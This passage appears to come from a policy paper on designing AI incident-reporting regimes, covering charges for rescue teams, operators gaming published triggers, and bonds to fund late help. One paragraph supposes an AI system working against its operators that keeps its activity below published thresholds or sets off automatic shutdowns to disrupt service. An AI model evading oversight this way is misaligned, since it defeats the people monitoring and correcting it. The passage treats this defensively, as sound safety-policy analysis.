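The split handles the problem better because it can separate a report from a request for help. Reports would always be free. The early charge would apply only to operators who asked for the team, so an operator who valued the team at less than 2 would not ask for it. A near miss could go into the "alert" category that Gomez and colleagues use, and the rescuers would spend a few hours reading the report.

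However, a developer that needs no help pays no late charge, so the charge gives it no reason to report quickly. For these developers, legal protection would also have to shrink the longer they wait to report.

### Gamed triggers

If a trigger is published, operators know what to stay below. A developer could describe one spreading fault as several small ones, each too minor to meet the trigger. Gomez and colleagues suggest judging incidents together when they occur within a set period and share a technical fault, a model capability or a context, much as EU rules require financial firms to do.

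Some triggers are also too hard to apply under pressure. Few engineers could decide overnight whether an incident infringed fundamental-rights law. Gomez and Machado suggest choosing measurable substitutes beforehand and testing them on realistic cases.

Open-ended reporting terms have no fixed trigger for operators to game, but they give operators an easy excuse for not reporting, since nobody can prove that a silent operator should have known its incident mattered.

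If a regime combined fixed rules with discretion, the fixed rules could cover a short list of events and apply without proof of harm. Gomez and colleagues would reserve this treatment for cases in which there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. The list would also discourage operators from misstating an incident's severity if the same event both entitled them to a visiting team and started the charge for late reporting. An operator that played down an incident would lose its claim to the team, and one that exaggerated would have to pay for a team it didn't need. An operator could still lie about when it found out. As in the aviation programme, the reporting clock could start when the operator should have known, and the visiting team could check the date against the logs.

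An AI system working against its operators might read the published terms, as developers would. It might then keep its activity below a known threshold, or set off an automatic shutdown to disrupt a service. This is speculative, but it is a reason to publish what help reporters will get while keeping detection methods secret.

### Rescuers who cannot refuse

Governments will send help if a concealed incident starts to hurt their own people, whatever the terms are. A fixed rule that denied help to concealers would probably fail as other published limits have. Open terms have the same weakness, because operators can work out what the rescuers will do. Suppose operators come to expect that concealers will eventually get as much help as reporters, so that H rises from 5 to 12. Silence then costs 33.2, so a pessimist under the split, for whom reporting costs 34, now stays silent. With free fixed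 help, the operator still reports, because reporting costs only 28.

Rescuers could send the help and charge for it afterwards. A bill of 7 would bring the value of late help back to 5, and silence would again mean a loss of 36. A promise to collect a debt is easier to keep than a promise to withhold help, because collection can wait until the danger has passed and hurts only the debtor. But a small developer may have nothing left to pay with, so the money would have to be secured beforehand, through a bond like Mengesha's or compulsory insurance. The rescuers could also direct late help to the victims and do nothing for the concealer beyond switching off its system.

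Collecting money from states is harder. An international body could ask a small country for a bond when it joined, but it would have trouble collecting from the United States or China, which host most of the leading developers. For those two countries, the main deterrent to hiding an incident would be the risk that the other might hide the next one.
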